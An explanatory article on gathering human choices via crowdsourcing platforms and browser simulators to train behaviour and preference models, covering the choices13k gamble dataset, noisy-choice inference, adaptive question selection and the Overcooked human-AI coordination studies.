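# Collecting human choices through crowdsourcing platforms and simulators to train models of behaviour

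## Behaviour models and the data they are trained on

Crowdsourcing platforms are websites where researchers hire large numbers of people for short online tasks. The answers have become a common source of training data for models of human behaviour. Choosing between two gambles is among the simplest of these tasks. For example, a researcher might ask participants to choose between a 50/50 chance of winning or losing $100 and a certain $0. Most people take the certain $0. Each training example consists of a description of the two gambles and one participant's answer. A model trained on enough examples, with different amounts and odds, can predict the share of people likely to pick each gamble in a new pair.

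*Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) opens with this gamble. The paper's model outputs a probability rather than a single answer, because one person's choices vary from occasion to occasion and people differ from one another.

A behaviour model is trained to predict what a person will do or choose in a given situation. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests for such models, expresses this task as a conditional probability, the chance of a behaviour given the person's characteristics and context. A preference model instead scores how much people would prefer an outcome. Researchers train it on people's comparisons, and call it a reward model when they use its scores to train another system. The distinction matters whenever people make mistakes. If someone means to press the left button but presses the one on the right, their action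 is a correct example for a behaviour model but a misleading one for a preference model.

### What the models are for

Sometimes prediction is the only aim, as when an economist wants to know how people will respond to a price. For *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) assembled about 1.4 million individual decisions from questionnaires, personal writing, online posts and experiments to train and test a language model named Chiron. Across 29 domains, its mean accuracy in predicting individuals was 0.504, compared with 0.393 to 0.418 for leading general-purpose language models. The developers ran these tests themselves, and Chiron's accuracy is still far from perfect.

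Other researchers want a model that can stand in for people while an assistant is trained. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the need with two small games. In the competitive game, a machine that plans for perfect play by its human opponent chooses the branch that guarantees it 3 points, and it gets 7 when the human slips. In the cooperative game, a machine that plans for perfect play chooses the branch that offers 8 points if both play well, and both get 1 when the human slips. Unlike an opponent's mistakes, a partner's mistakes hurt the machine, so an assistant has to train with a model that errs as people do.

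The most ambitious use of behavioural data is to infer what people want. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning, which means finding the reward a person was pursuing from a record of their behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists independently developed much the same mathematics to estimate consumers' preferences from purchases and other decisions.

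### Three kinds of data

Choices between described options, such as two gambles, are the most compact kind of data. The screen shows everything the participant needs to make the choice, and the researcher knows exactly what it showed.

A simulator yields trajectories, the recorded sequences of situations and actions in each run. Each step can serve as a training example for behaviour cloning, which is supervised training of a model to reproduce the action a person took in each recorded situation. Carroll and colleagues used this method to build a stand-in for their assistant's human partner, from recordings of people playing a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked* together. Successive steps depend on one another, so a thousand steps from one player carry less information than a thousand answers from separate people.

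In the remaining kind of data, a participant watches two behaviours and says which is better. Comparisons help when nobody can write down the goal and few people could demonstrate it well. For example, comparing a robot's two attempts to scramble an egg is easier than steering the robot to do it.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats all of these kinds of data as choices from a set of options, so one formula applies to them all. The set contains two options when a person compares two behaviours, and every possible course of action when the person acts in a simulator.

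### The noisy-choice formula

For two options, A and B, the standard formula is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(U(A) − U(B))))

P(A) is the probability that the person chooses A. U(A) and U(B) are the utilities of the two options, meaning how much each is worth to the person. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. The number b sets how closely choices follow utility. When b is 0, the person picks at random, and when b is large, they almost always pick the option with the higher utility.

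This example assumes that this person feels a loss twice as strongly as an equal gain. If A is the opening gamble and B is the certain $0, then A is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 = −50 and B is worth 0. With b = 0.02, the exponent is −0.02 × (−50) = 1, so the probability that the person accepts the gamble is P(A) = 1 / (1 + 2.718), or about 27%.

Researchers interpret the randomness in this formula differently. Many computer scientists read it as decision noise, which is variation unrelated to the options' value to the person, such as slips and guessing. Rawat and Rust set out the economists' derivation, in which the person makes no mistakes. Each option has an extra component of value that the person knows and the observer does not, and the person always takes the option with the highest total value. If those hidden components follow the extreme value distribution, a particular bell-like curve,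 the observer sees exactly the probabilities above, with b equal to one divided by the spread of the hidden components. A low b can therefore mean either that the participant chose carelessly or that the researcher doesn't know much of what determines the options' value to the participant.

Choices determine only the product of b and U, so halving b and doubling every utility leaves the 27% unchanged. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a person who is noisier than the researcher assumed looks the same as a person with a rescaled reward.

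The formula can also be used to infer what people value from their choices. Suppose a researcher thinks the person is equally likely to count losses double or to count them once. The probability of a refusal is 0.73 if the person counts losses double, and 0.50 if they count them once, because the two options are then worth the same to them. One refusal raises the researcher's confidence that the person counts losses double from 50% to 59%, and ten refusals in a row raise it to 98%.

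The inference depends on an accurate value of b. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating b is particularly harmful, and the gamble shows why. Suppose the person does count losses double but accepts the gamble once by accident. A researcher who assumes b = 0.02 lowers the probability of double counting from 50% to 35%, while one who assumes b = 0.2 lowers it to less than 0.01% and effectively rules out the truth.

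### Why a model of people needs data

People depart from optimal choice in consistent directions, so researchers can't replace human data with calculated optimal choices plus random noise. For example, people typically choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days, but they sometimes choose $100 now over $110 tomorrow. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, use this reversal as an example of something no optimal agent would do.

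Under expected utility theory, the value of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. Psychologists have tried to describe how people's choices depart from this theory. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, replaces the probabilities with distorted weights and treats outcomes as gains or losses. Researchers have since found that people also tend to assume the worst outcome, treat all outcomes as equally likely and avoid immediate regret. Bourgin and colleagues argue that no single theory yet captures all the known departures.

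Treating these patterns as noise gives poor results when the aim is to infer goals. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested this assumption in a driving environment, on a driver who looked only a short way ahead, and the inferred reward was poor. In many cases, knowing the type of error but misjudging its strength still gave much better results than assuming noise. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues more generally that a noise model that cannot explain behaviour when the goal is known cannot recover the goal when it is unknown.

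General-purpose language models learn a good deal about people from text, but they predict human choices better after training on recorded ones. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 such models on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices from 160 psychological experiments. Before this training, one small model assigned a probability of roughly 48% to the choice a participant made; afterwards, it assigned roughly 59%. A model with over 20 times as many parameters, trained on the same choices, reached about 60%.

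### Goals and errors

The researcher cannot tell from any of this which choices were errors. The person who refuses the gamble 73% of the time may feel losses twice as strongly as gains, or may value every dollar alike but act as though the chance of losing were 75%. In the second case the gamble is worth 0.25 × 100 − 0.75 × 100, which is also −50, so the formula gives the same 27% chance of accepting.

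A further question can settle that dispute by offering a choice between a certain $0 and a 50/50 chance of winning $200 or losing $100. A person who feels losses double values this gamble at 0 and accepts half the time, while a person who misjudges the odds values it at −25 and accepts 38% of the time. But no gamble can distinguish a genuine dislike of losses from a mistake in which the person values gains and losses equally but doubles losses out of a reflex they would disown on reflection. These two explanations differ only in whether a helpful system should shield the person from losses or talk them out of the fear.

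Armstrong and Mindermann proved the general version in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They split a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. An observer sees only the actions. Their first theorem is that any reward function can produce any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward. Someone who always refuses the gamble may dislike losses and plan sensibly, may want the gamble but always do the opposite of what they want, or may want nothing and refuse from habit.

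Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is not enough to identify their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and they show that the absurd explanations are among the simplest. Any program that generates the behaviour needs only a few more lines to describe a person who wants nothing and acts that way anyway. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity cannot be used to distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite.

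They also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the form and strength of every human bias. This is a conjecture and the weakest step, because the sensible explanation could be long without any shorter program being able to generate the same behaviour. The sign reversal does not depend on this conjecture.

In the discussion under Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, a reader objected that ordinary behaviour rules out the absurd cases, because a man who picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich evidently did not want to stab himself. Armstrong replied that any particular reward is easy to rule out, but a great many others remain. The reader has a point about the extremes, since hardly anyone doubts that people are at least roughly competent at getting what they want. However, that assumption does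 not help settle whether dislike of losses is a preference or a mistake.

Observed behaviour alone cannot show what people want, because rival explanations of their goals and errors predict the same actions. This doesn't matter for predicting actions, but researchers who want to infer goals need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which cannot be derived from behaviour. In a task where pay depends on the score, for example, the researcher can take the score as the participant's goal and study the errors directly. Shah and colleagues tested this approach with simulated decision-makers, learning their errors on tasks with known rewards and then inferring unknown rewards on other tasks. It brought some benefit, but their neural network planned so much less accurately than an exact method that the losses far outweighed the gain. Real participants may also care about finishing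 quickly as well as about the money.

### What an experiment offers that everyday records do not

An advantage of experiments is that the researcher sets the options, including their payoffs, so the data include the alternatives each participant saw. A log of car journeys records the route each driver took, but not the other routes they considered, the errand they were on or whether a passenger felt sick.

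Researchers who run their own experiments can also vary the conditions of a choice, such as the price. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and changed the tax little. Purchase records from such a country provide almost no direct evidence of what buyers would do under a low tax, so economists had to estimate buyers' preferences and simulate the answer. A survey experiment could quote different prices to different people, although their answers would be weaker evidence than purchases at real prices.

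Many people can also answer the same question, whereas no two drivers set off in quite the same traffic. If a hundred participants face the same gamble, the share who accept it is a direct estimate of P(A). This repetition is expensive. Bourgin and colleagues note that the organisers of two choice-prediction competitions could collect choices on only 90 and 210 problems, because each problem needed many participants before the shares stabilised.

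Records of everyday behaviour are large and capture choices with real stakes. Rawat and Rust report that a model of route preferences built from 110 million Google Maps trips improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Experimental data are scarcer than the number of experiments suggests, because researchers rarely publish individual answers. Ye and colleagues therefore had to create virtual respondents whose answers matched the averages and spreads in published papers.

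### Where the human data go in training

Researchers train models in two rounds because the data of interest is scarce. The first round, called pretraining, uses more plentiful data. The second, called fine-tuning, continues training on the data of interest. Fine-tuning adjusts the internal settings the model reached in the first round, so it takes fewer examples than training a model from scratch.

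Human data can be saved for the last stage of training. Bourgin and colleagues first trained a network to copy a psychological theory's predictions for tens of thousands of invented gambles, which needed no human labels, and then fine-tuned it on real choices. They call the pretrained network a cognitive model prior. The network learns the general pattern of human choice from the theory, and fine-tuning corrects it where the theory is wrong. A fairly small set of human choices can be enough for this if it resembles the situations in which the model will be used.

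Researchers can also pretrain a model on human data pooled from many studies, then fine-tune it on a narrower set, such as one new experiment. Breadth then matters more in the pretraining data than a close match to the target task, and a quirk shared by all the pooled studies may carry over to every model trained on them. The same dataset can be used for either pretraining or fine-tuning. Oh and Gobet used Psych-101 to fine-tune models that had already been trained on ordinary text, and it becomes pretraining data for anyone who trains one of those models further on their own study.

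## Choosing the questions, the payment and the number of answers

A researcher who trains a behaviour model on choices between gambles has to decide which gambles to show, how many people should answer each one and how to pay them. These decisions affect the data, as in the choices13k dataset, which Bourgin and colleagues collected on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. It contains 242,879 judgments on 13,006 problems, each a choice between two gambles.

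The problems came from a program that generates gambles by fixed rules. Gamble A has at most two outcomes. Gamble B pays a fixed amount with some probability and otherwise the result of a lottery, which can have many outcomes. Bourgin and colleagues generated about 100,000 distinct problems and drew their 13,006 at random.

Each participant chose several times in a row on each of 20 problems. On 16 of the problems, participants saw after every choice what they had won and what the other gamble would have paid, but they got no such feedback on the other four. Participants earned $0.75 plus a bonus of 10% of their winnings from one randomly drawn problem.

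Bourgin and colleagues excluded anyone who chose the same side of the screen on more than 80% of trials, which suggests clicking without reading. This rule rarely excludes honest participants. If each gamble is equally likely to appear on either side, someone who picks one gamble per problem and sticks to it would be excluded about once in 400 sessions.

The feedback affects what a model can learn from the data. Someone who reads that a gamble has a 5% chance of paying 54 points, and then wins 5 points several times in a row, may stop believing that 54 is possible. Most of choices13k therefore records people learning from results as well as weighing stated odds. A researcher who wants to predict choices made from a description alone, such as whether someone accepts an insurance offer after reading it, should check the model separately on the problems without feedback.

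### Random problems and hand-picked ones

Psychologists have usually picked problems by hand to expose a particular departure from expected utility theory. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) analysed 9,831 problems from the choices13k collection. They note that influential earlier papers used a few dozen problems and that the largest previous dataset had fewer than 300.

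That dataset came from the 2018 Choice Prediction Competition (CPC18). *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) lists the effects that the CPC18 problems target, such as the extra weight people give to outcomes that are certain and the appeal of a gamble that could bring them back to even. That description covers only part of the set, since the organisers selected four of the nine groups of problems at random, according to *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019).

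Hand-picked problems are an efficient way to show that an effect exists, but a model trained only on them will learn that the effect is common. Peterson and colleagues found that people gave too much weight to unlikely outcomes, as prospect theory predicts, but much less than earlier studies typically found. They attribute the difference partly to their wider range of problems.

Random sampling also reveals failures that nobody was looking for. For example, prospect theory predicted poorly when every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other. Psychologists have little reason to ask whether people prefer $10 to $5, but some participants take the $5, and a behaviour model has to predict how many.

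However, the problems are random only within the generator's rules. A model trained on choices13k has learned how people choose between gambles of one particular form, and the generator's mix of amounts and odds may not resemble the risks people face in daily life. A known effect may also appear in so few random problems that missing it hardly changes the model's overall error. A small hand-picked test set is therefore worth adding.

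### Many problems or many answers

CPC18 has few problems and many answers to each. Its 926 participants each made 25 choices on each of 30 problems, for a total of 694,500 decisions. The dataset covers 270 problems, with about 103 people per problem. Choices13k has 242,879 judgments, with about 16 people per problem. With 103 people per problem, the same number of judgments would have covered about 2,360 problems.

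Collecting few answers per problem makes each observed choice rate less accurate. If people choose gamble A with probability p, and a researcher estimates p from n independent choices, the average squared error of the estimate is p(1 − p)/n. Even a perfect model would show this much error, because researchers compare its prediction with the estimate rather than p.

The right value of n for choices13k is unclear because each person made five choices on a problem. Sixteen people supply 80 observations if those five choices are independent, but only 16 if everyone repeats their first choice.

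| True choice rate | Error if repeated choices are independent (n = 80) | Error if repeated choices are identical (n = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0031 | 0.0156 |
| 80% | 0.0020 | 0.0100 |
| 95% | 0.0006 | 0.0030 |

The lowest mean squared error (MSE) in Bourgin and colleagues' published benchmark scores is 0.0091, for a neural network. If a participant's repeated choices are independent, sampling error explains at most about a third of this, and the network's predictions could still improve a lot. If the repeated choices are identical, sampling error alone would reach 0.0091 when 82% of choices go to one option, so the network could already be about as accurate as the data can show.

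One participant's record suggests that a person's repeated answers to the same problem are mostly the same. The supplement to *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), which documents the experiments in Psych-101, prints part of a choices13k session. In three of the four complete problems, the participant made the same choice all five times, and in the other they switched once. But this person also chose a 99% chance of 15 points over a certain 20 points all five times, so the repetition may reflect inattention. Researchers can settle the question by keeping every answer and measuring how often people repeat themselves.

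Sampling error does less harm in training than in testing. A network learns from many similar problems, so observed rates that are too high on some tend to offset rates that are too low on others. More problems also let researchers train more flexible models. Peterson and colleagues trained a network to find the curve relating money to utility. It needed about a quarter of their roughly 9,000 training problems to beat every curve theorists had proposed.

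The amount of data can change which theory appears best. Cumulative prospect theory, the modern version of prospect theory, predicted choices better than the original when there were as few problems as in earlier experiments, but worse when there were more. A psychological model called BEAST, which adds the results of simple mental simulations to a gamble's average payoff, predicted choices better than all the other models on small datasets, but worse than an unconstrained neural network on the full one.

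Twenty problems per person are too few to train a separate model of each participant, so Peterson and colleagues fine-tuned a model of the whole group on some of each participant's choices. The fine-tuned models had an average MSE of 0.058 on the remaining choices, compared with 0.063 for prospect theory fitted the same way.

### How many problems to test on

A test set also needs many problems, however many people answer each one. Bourgin and colleagues showed this by repeatedly drawing random sets of problems from choices13k and measuring the error of the same model, BEAST, on each set. The error varied widely between sets of 210 problems, the size of the CPC18 training set, and much less between sets of about 6,500. This is expected because the spread of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so 31 times as many problems should make the spread about 5.6 times narrower.

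Such swings are a problem when the differences between models are small. On CPC18, a machine-learning model that used features from psychological theory had an MSE of 0.0068, compared with 0.0070 for BEAST. When two models are tested on the same problems, an unusually easy or hard set tends to affect both scores, so the difference between them varies less than either score does. Even so, a difference of 0.0002 on a small test set is weak evidence that one model is better.

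Researchers can collect few answers per training problem and many per test problem. With the choices13k budget, 100 people could have answered each of 1,000 test problems and 16 people each of about 8,900 training problems. The sampling error on the test problems would then have been at most 0.0025, even if each person repeated their first choice every time.

### Letting earlier answers choose the next question

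Adaptive selection uses the answers so far to choose the next question. Suppose a researcher wants to find the smallest prize, in whole dollars from $101 to $200, for which someone would accept a 50/50 gamble between winning the prize and losing $100. If the person answers consistently, halving the range each time takes at most seven questions. Asking about the prizes in random order takes about 67 questions on average, because the researcher has to ask about both the smallest acceptable prize and the one just below it.

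*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) applied the idea to comparisons of two trajectories of a simulated car or robot. It scores a trajectory as a weighted sum of its features, which for a car might include its speed and its distance from other cars. The algorithm keeps a range of plausible weights and searches for the comparison that would rule out as many of them as possible, whichever answer the person gives.

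Choosing questions one at a time is slow because the participant waits while the computer selects the next one. It also prevents people from answering in parallel, which is a large part of crowdsourcing's appeal. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore choose ten questions at once. The ten most informative questions are often nearly identical, so one version of their algorithm starts with the 200 most informative. It repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and drops the less informative one until ten remain.

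Bıyık and Sadigh conclude that their method needs only a few questions, but the guarantee they prove is much weaker. Under this guarantee, the method may need 2.3 times as many questions as the best adaptive strategy to rule out at least 90% as much if it asks them one at a time, and 23 times as many if it asks them in batches of ten. The batch figure is ten times higher because the proof pessimistically assumes that nine of the ten questions in every batch provide no information. The guarantee also does not show how many questions the method saves over random selection, because it compares the method only with the best adaptive strategy.

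As written, the 2018 selection rule also gives a perfect score to a question that compares two identical trajectories, because each answer has a probability of one half whatever the weights. The answer to such a question reveals nothing about the weights. After earlier work found failures in this rule, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) used a different one. The new rule selects questions by how much their answers are expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights, so an identical pair scores zero.

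Adaptive selection works best when the researcher already has a good formula with a few unknown numbers in it. It is riskier for discovering how people behave, because the algorithm selects only questions about what the formula leaves uncertain. If the formula assumed that people always prefer more money, the algorithm would never offer a choice between $10 and $5, and the researcher wouldn't find out that some participants take the $5. The test questions should still be a random sample, because a model's error on specially chosen questions doesn't measure how well it predicts answers to ordinary ones.

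### Paying for one choice

Paying for every choice would be expensive, and participants could offset a loss on one gamble with winnings on another. Bourgin and colleagues based the bonus on one randomly drawn choice, so any choice might count. This makes the incentive for each choice small. In a sample choices13k problem from *SimBench* (2025), a collection of 20 datasets for testing whether language models can predict human answers, one gamble pays about $24.65 on average and the other $21.10. Picking the better gamble adds about 36 cents, a tenth of the difference, to the expected bonus if that choice is drawn. With 20 problems and five choices on each, the chance of this is 1 in 100, so choosing well is worth about a third of a cent.

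The payment rule has a more serious effect on choices that involve losses. Participants in choices13k read in the instructions that their bonus would be $0.00 if the drawn reward was negative, so they could not lose money. A 50/50 gamble to win or lose $100 pays a bonus of $10 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an expected bonus of $5. A certain $0 pays no bonus, so even someone who hates losing money has a reason to gamble. When both gambles offer only losses, the bonus is zero either way, and participants have no financial reason to prefer one.

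This could hide a real dislike of losses. With the noisy-choice formula and b = 0.02, a person who counts losses double accepts the $100 gamble 27% of the time. If the same person treats the loss as zero because of the payment rule, the gamble is worth 50 to them and they accept it 73% of the time. Suppose half the participants treat the loss as zero and half count the stated loss. The average acceptance rate is then 50%, the same as the formula gives for people who weigh gains and losses equally. A model trained on the stated payoffs would therefore estimate no dislike of losses, even though everyone in the group counts losses double.

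The rule can also reverse which gamble is better. In one problem from the printed session, the first gamble offered an 80% chance of winning 10 points and a 20% chance of losing 25. The second offered an 80% chance of winning 5 points and otherwise nothing. The second gamble has the higher average payoff (4 points versus 3), but if losses count as zero, the first does (8 points versus 4). The participant chose the second gamble all five times, so this person does not seem to have been exploiting the rule.

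Peterson and colleagues' results suggest that many others took losses seriously too. If everyone had treated losses as costing nothing, the curve relating money to utility would be flat below zero. Their most accurate interpretable model instead combines two such curves, one that treats gains and losses symmetrically and one that gives losses extra weight. Some tendency to discount losses is still possible. They also found that prospect theory did poorly on problems that set likely losses against high uncertainty, where people who discounted losses would find the uncertain gamble more attractive.

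Bourgin and colleagues do not discuss how the rule might affect choices about losses, and neither does the main article by Peterson and colleagues. *SimBench* repeats the rule without comment. The instructions in the Psych-101 version omit the bonus, so a language model trained on that version gets no indication that a 25-point loss cost the participant nothing.

Researchers can make losses real by giving participants money to lose. If each participant starts with $10 and the bonus rate is 10%, the $10 covers losses of up to $100. For 12,000 participants, this requires $120,000 upfront, although deductions would recover some of it. Giving each participant $1 and using a 1% rate costs a tenth as much, but the incentive is also a tenth as strong. People may also take more risks with money they have just received than with their own.

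The cheaper alternative is to tell participants that the losses are hypothetical. The instructions are then accurate, though people may choose differently when nothing is at stake. Whichever payment rule the researchers use, the training data should record it. A model can learn the effect of payment only if the payment varies, so it would help to run a few hundred problems under two rules.

### What choices13k cost

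At 20 problems per person, 242,879 judgments require about 12,100 sessions. At $0.75 per session, base pay comes to about $9,100, before bonuses, platform fees and any pay for people the researchers later excluded.

Published participant counts are higher. *SimBench* gives 14,711, and the Psych-101 supplement gives 13,735 participants who made 1,097,375 choices. The supplement's figures imply about 80 choices per person, or 16 problems with five choices each, and *SimBench*'s count implies 16 or 17 judgments per person. The average participant therefore seems to have contributed fewer than 20 problems to the data. At these participant counts, total base pay would be between $10,300 and $11,000.

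The average number of people per problem is also uncertain. Dividing 242,879 judgments by 13,006 problems gives about 19, while Bourgin and colleagues report 16. *SimBench* lists 14,568 questions with an average of 17 responses, probably because it counts a problem twice if some participants saw it with feedback and others without.

Bonuses probably cost more than base pay. The 20 choices in the four complete problems of the printed session earned an average of 14.1 points, which would give a bonus of $1.41. If that was typical, bonuses totalled between $17,000 and $21,000, so a researcher planning a similar study could save more by reducing the payoffs than by cutting the base rate.

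## Recording people's actions in a simulator

In a simulator, each action changes the situation the participant faces next, whereas a choice between two gambles usually has no effect on the next question. Someone who walks down the wrong corridor has to notice the mistake and turn back, and the recording shows how long that took. In a two-player game, it also shows how each player responded to the other.

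Recordings of people recovering from mistakes are valuable because a cloned model makes mistakes too, and these recordings give it examples of recovery to copy. For example, if a model does something no person would do on 2% of steps, it will do so about eight times in a run of 400 steps. Each time, it may end up in a situation that people rarely reach.

The drawback is that the researcher no longer controls which choices people face. Two pairs of players who start in the same place soon face different situations, so the researcher can rarely measure directly how often people choose each option in a given situation, the way they can with gambles.

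### Building a simulator for strangers

People on a crowdsourcing platform work on their own computers, so the simulator should open in a web browser. *Habitat-Web* (Ramrakhya, Undersander and colleagues, 2022) ran the whole simulation in the browser, where participants from Mechanical Turk steered a virtual robot through 3D scans of real buildings. *ROBOTURK* (Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) ran simulated robot arms on cloud servers and streamed video to each participant, so even a slow computer could display the simulation.

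Streaming adds a delay. If the picture takes 120 milliseconds to reach the participant and the participant's command takes another 120 to return, each action reaches the simulator at least 240 milliseconds after the situation that prompted it. In a simulator that runs at 20 steps a second, that is almost five steps. A model would learn from mismatched pairs if each action were matched to the situation in the simulator when the action arrived, so the log should record when each picture appeared on the participant's screen. Running the simulation in the browser avoids this problem for a single player, but a shared game still has to send each player's actions to the other.

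Mandlekar and colleagues tested slow connections on eight students and found no significant effect on how long the tasks took, but eight people are too few to rule out a modest effect. When users in California controlled simulations in China instead of Oregon, they took on average 28 seconds longer to sort objects into bins and 24 seconds longer to fit nuts onto pegs.

The controls made a larger difference. The sorting task took an average of 151 seconds with a keyboard, 113 with a 3D mouse, 90 with a phone that the participant moved through the air and 79 with a virtual-reality controller. A keyboard also changes the shape of the movement, because each key moves the arm along one axis. A model trained on keyboard recordings may learn staircase-like paths that reflect the keyboard rather than how people reach for things.

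Participants also need to learn the controls. The *Habitat-Web* task page listed the keys next to a one-line instruction, such as to find a chair and go to it. In pilot tests, participants had to guess when they were close enough to pick something up, so Ramrakhya and colleagues drew a box around any object within reach. A practice round would keep participants' first attempts at the controls out of the data. Varying the task order between participants also helps, because otherwise everyone does the first task as a beginner and the last with practice.

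A two-player game needs both participants online at once, and either can ruin the recording by leaving. If each independently has a 20% chance of leaving early, 36% of games will end early. The researcher still has to pay the participant who stayed.

The log should contain enough to replay the run, so that researchers can calculate new features years later, which they couldn't do from scores alone. *Habitat-Web* recorded the keys each participant pressed and the positions of the robot and the objects. In its object-moving task, it also recorded every 50 milliseconds of inactivity as an action, so the log preserved participants' hesitation.

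Which runs researchers should discard depends on what the data is for. *Habitat-Web* let participants submit a search only once the robot was within a metre of the object. Mandlekar and colleagues kept only the 2,218 successful runs out of 3,224. Keeping only successes makes sense for teaching a robot to do the task, but a behaviour model trained on the same data would predict that people almost never fail or give up. Researchers who want a behaviour model should discard only runs in which the participant wasn't trying or the software broke, and keep the other failures.

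### The Overcooked study

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of *Overcooked* and recorded pairs of Mechanical Turk workers playing it. The two players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points. At every timestep, a player can move in one of four directions, do nothing or interact with whatever is in front of them.

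The researchers discarded recordings that ended before the intended length of about 1,200 timesteps or had very low scores. The minimum score was roughly what one person could earn alone, so the rule removed pairs in which one player did all the work.

| Kitchen | Main difficulty | Approximate minimum score | Joint runs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Players collide in a small space | 220 | 16 |
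| Asymmetric Advantages | Each player is better placed for different jobs | 280 | 17 |
| Coordination Ring | Players must pass each other on a loop | 150 | 16 |
| Forced Coordination | Neither player can make and serve a soup alone | 160 | 12 |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over a counter beats carrying them | 180 | 15 |

One person playing alone would score nothing in the Forced Coordination kitchen, so the minimum score of 160 there must have been set on some other basis. In every kitchen, the minimum also removed pairs who tried hard but played badly. A model trained on the remaining runs therefore represents fairly competent pairs, and an assistant trained with that model gets little training with beginners.

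About 16 joint runs per kitchen gave roughly 18,000 timesteps, or 36,000 when each player's actions are counted separately. This is little data for a neural network, so the researchers described each situation with 64 hand-made features instead of the full map of the kitchen. The features included the direction the player faced and the positions of the partner, the nearest onion and the nearest dish. Situations that differ only in irrelevant details therefore give the network similar inputs. But the features describe only the present moment, so the model cannot represent a player who gradually learns a partner's habits.

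The researchers split the runs for each kitchen into two random halves and cloned a separate model from each. One model was the assistant's partner during training, and they kept the other back to stand in for people during testing. They trained five versions of each model and picked one of each by hand so that the stand-in scored slightly higher than the training partner, reasoning that a real person would probably play better than a clone. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clones still played much worse than people.

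The cloned models sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other. The researchers added a rule that made a model take a random action after three timesteps in the same position. They saw no significant side effects, but real players often stand still. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) fitted a rule-based model to recordings of *Overcooked* players and found an average chance of pausing of about 0.6 per timestep. If pauses were independent, a player would do nothing for three timesteps in a row about 22% of the time. A faithful copy of a person would therefore trigger the rule often, and the rule would make it pause less than the person does.

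The same team collected runs in four new kitchens on Mechanical Turk and used heuristics to remove those in which one or both players seemed disengaged. They kept 28 to 31 joint runs per kitchen, almost twice as many as in the first study. They split the runs so that both halves had similar average scores, which is safer than a purely random split with so few runs. That was still too little data to clone each participant separately, so the models describe an average player.

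### Results with the stand-in and with people

Carroll and colleagues trained the assistant by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn more points. They compared it with agents trained without a human model. Some of these agents were trained by self-play, in which an agent plays with copies of itself, and others were trained in a small population of agents.

The self-play and population agents scored very well with their usual partners but much worse with the stand-in, where they struggled to match even a clone of human play that had no further training. The assistant trained with a human model did much better, and one trained with the stand-in did better still. The difference between these two assistants measures how much the first lost because its model of people was inaccurate.

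The researchers then recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained on human data outperformed both alternatives in three kitchens and did about as well as the better one in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant over both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population agent (p < .01).

However, the advantage was smaller with people than with the stand-in. Carroll and colleagues suggest this is because people learn to work with an awkward partner. In the cramped kitchen, for example, the self-play agent kept trying to take one route to the serving area even when a person blocked it, and people learned to move out of the way. The stand-in could not learn this, so tests with it exaggerated how badly the self-play agent would do with people.

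The human study and the simulations also used different agents, which may account for some of the gap between their results. After the study with people, the researchers improved the training settings and updated the simulated results but did not repeat the human study.

The result with people also depends on which runs the analysis includes. The researchers removed 41 of at most 300 runs because the recording was broken or the person did not try to cooperate. Many participants knew that their partner was a machine and seemed to be testing its limits, for example by getting in its way. With the removed runs included, the advantage over the population agent remained, but the advantage over self-play was not quite significant (p = .06). Researchers should choose the exclusion rule before they see the scores and, as this study did, report the result with and without the excluded runs.

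### Whether cooperation needs human data

The study did not settle whether training with a clone taught the assistant about people or merely exposed it to more varied situations, since a clone behaves less predictably than a self-play partner. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely because their population agent should then also have become more adaptable and did not, although that population had only three members.

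Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used a much more varied set of machine partners. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so that different agents developed different habits, such as which way to step when two cooks meet. They saved a copy of each agent before training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end of training, which gave them 96 partners ranging from unskilled to expert. They then trained a new agent to play well with all of them, a method they call Fictitious Co-Play.

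The new agent needed to train with partners of varied skill to perform well. When it was paired with a model trained to imitate people, the team delivered an average of 10.6 soups per run, but this fell to 4.7 when the agent had trained only with the 32 fully trained experts. With an untrained partner, the same restriction lowered the average from 8.6 to 1.0.

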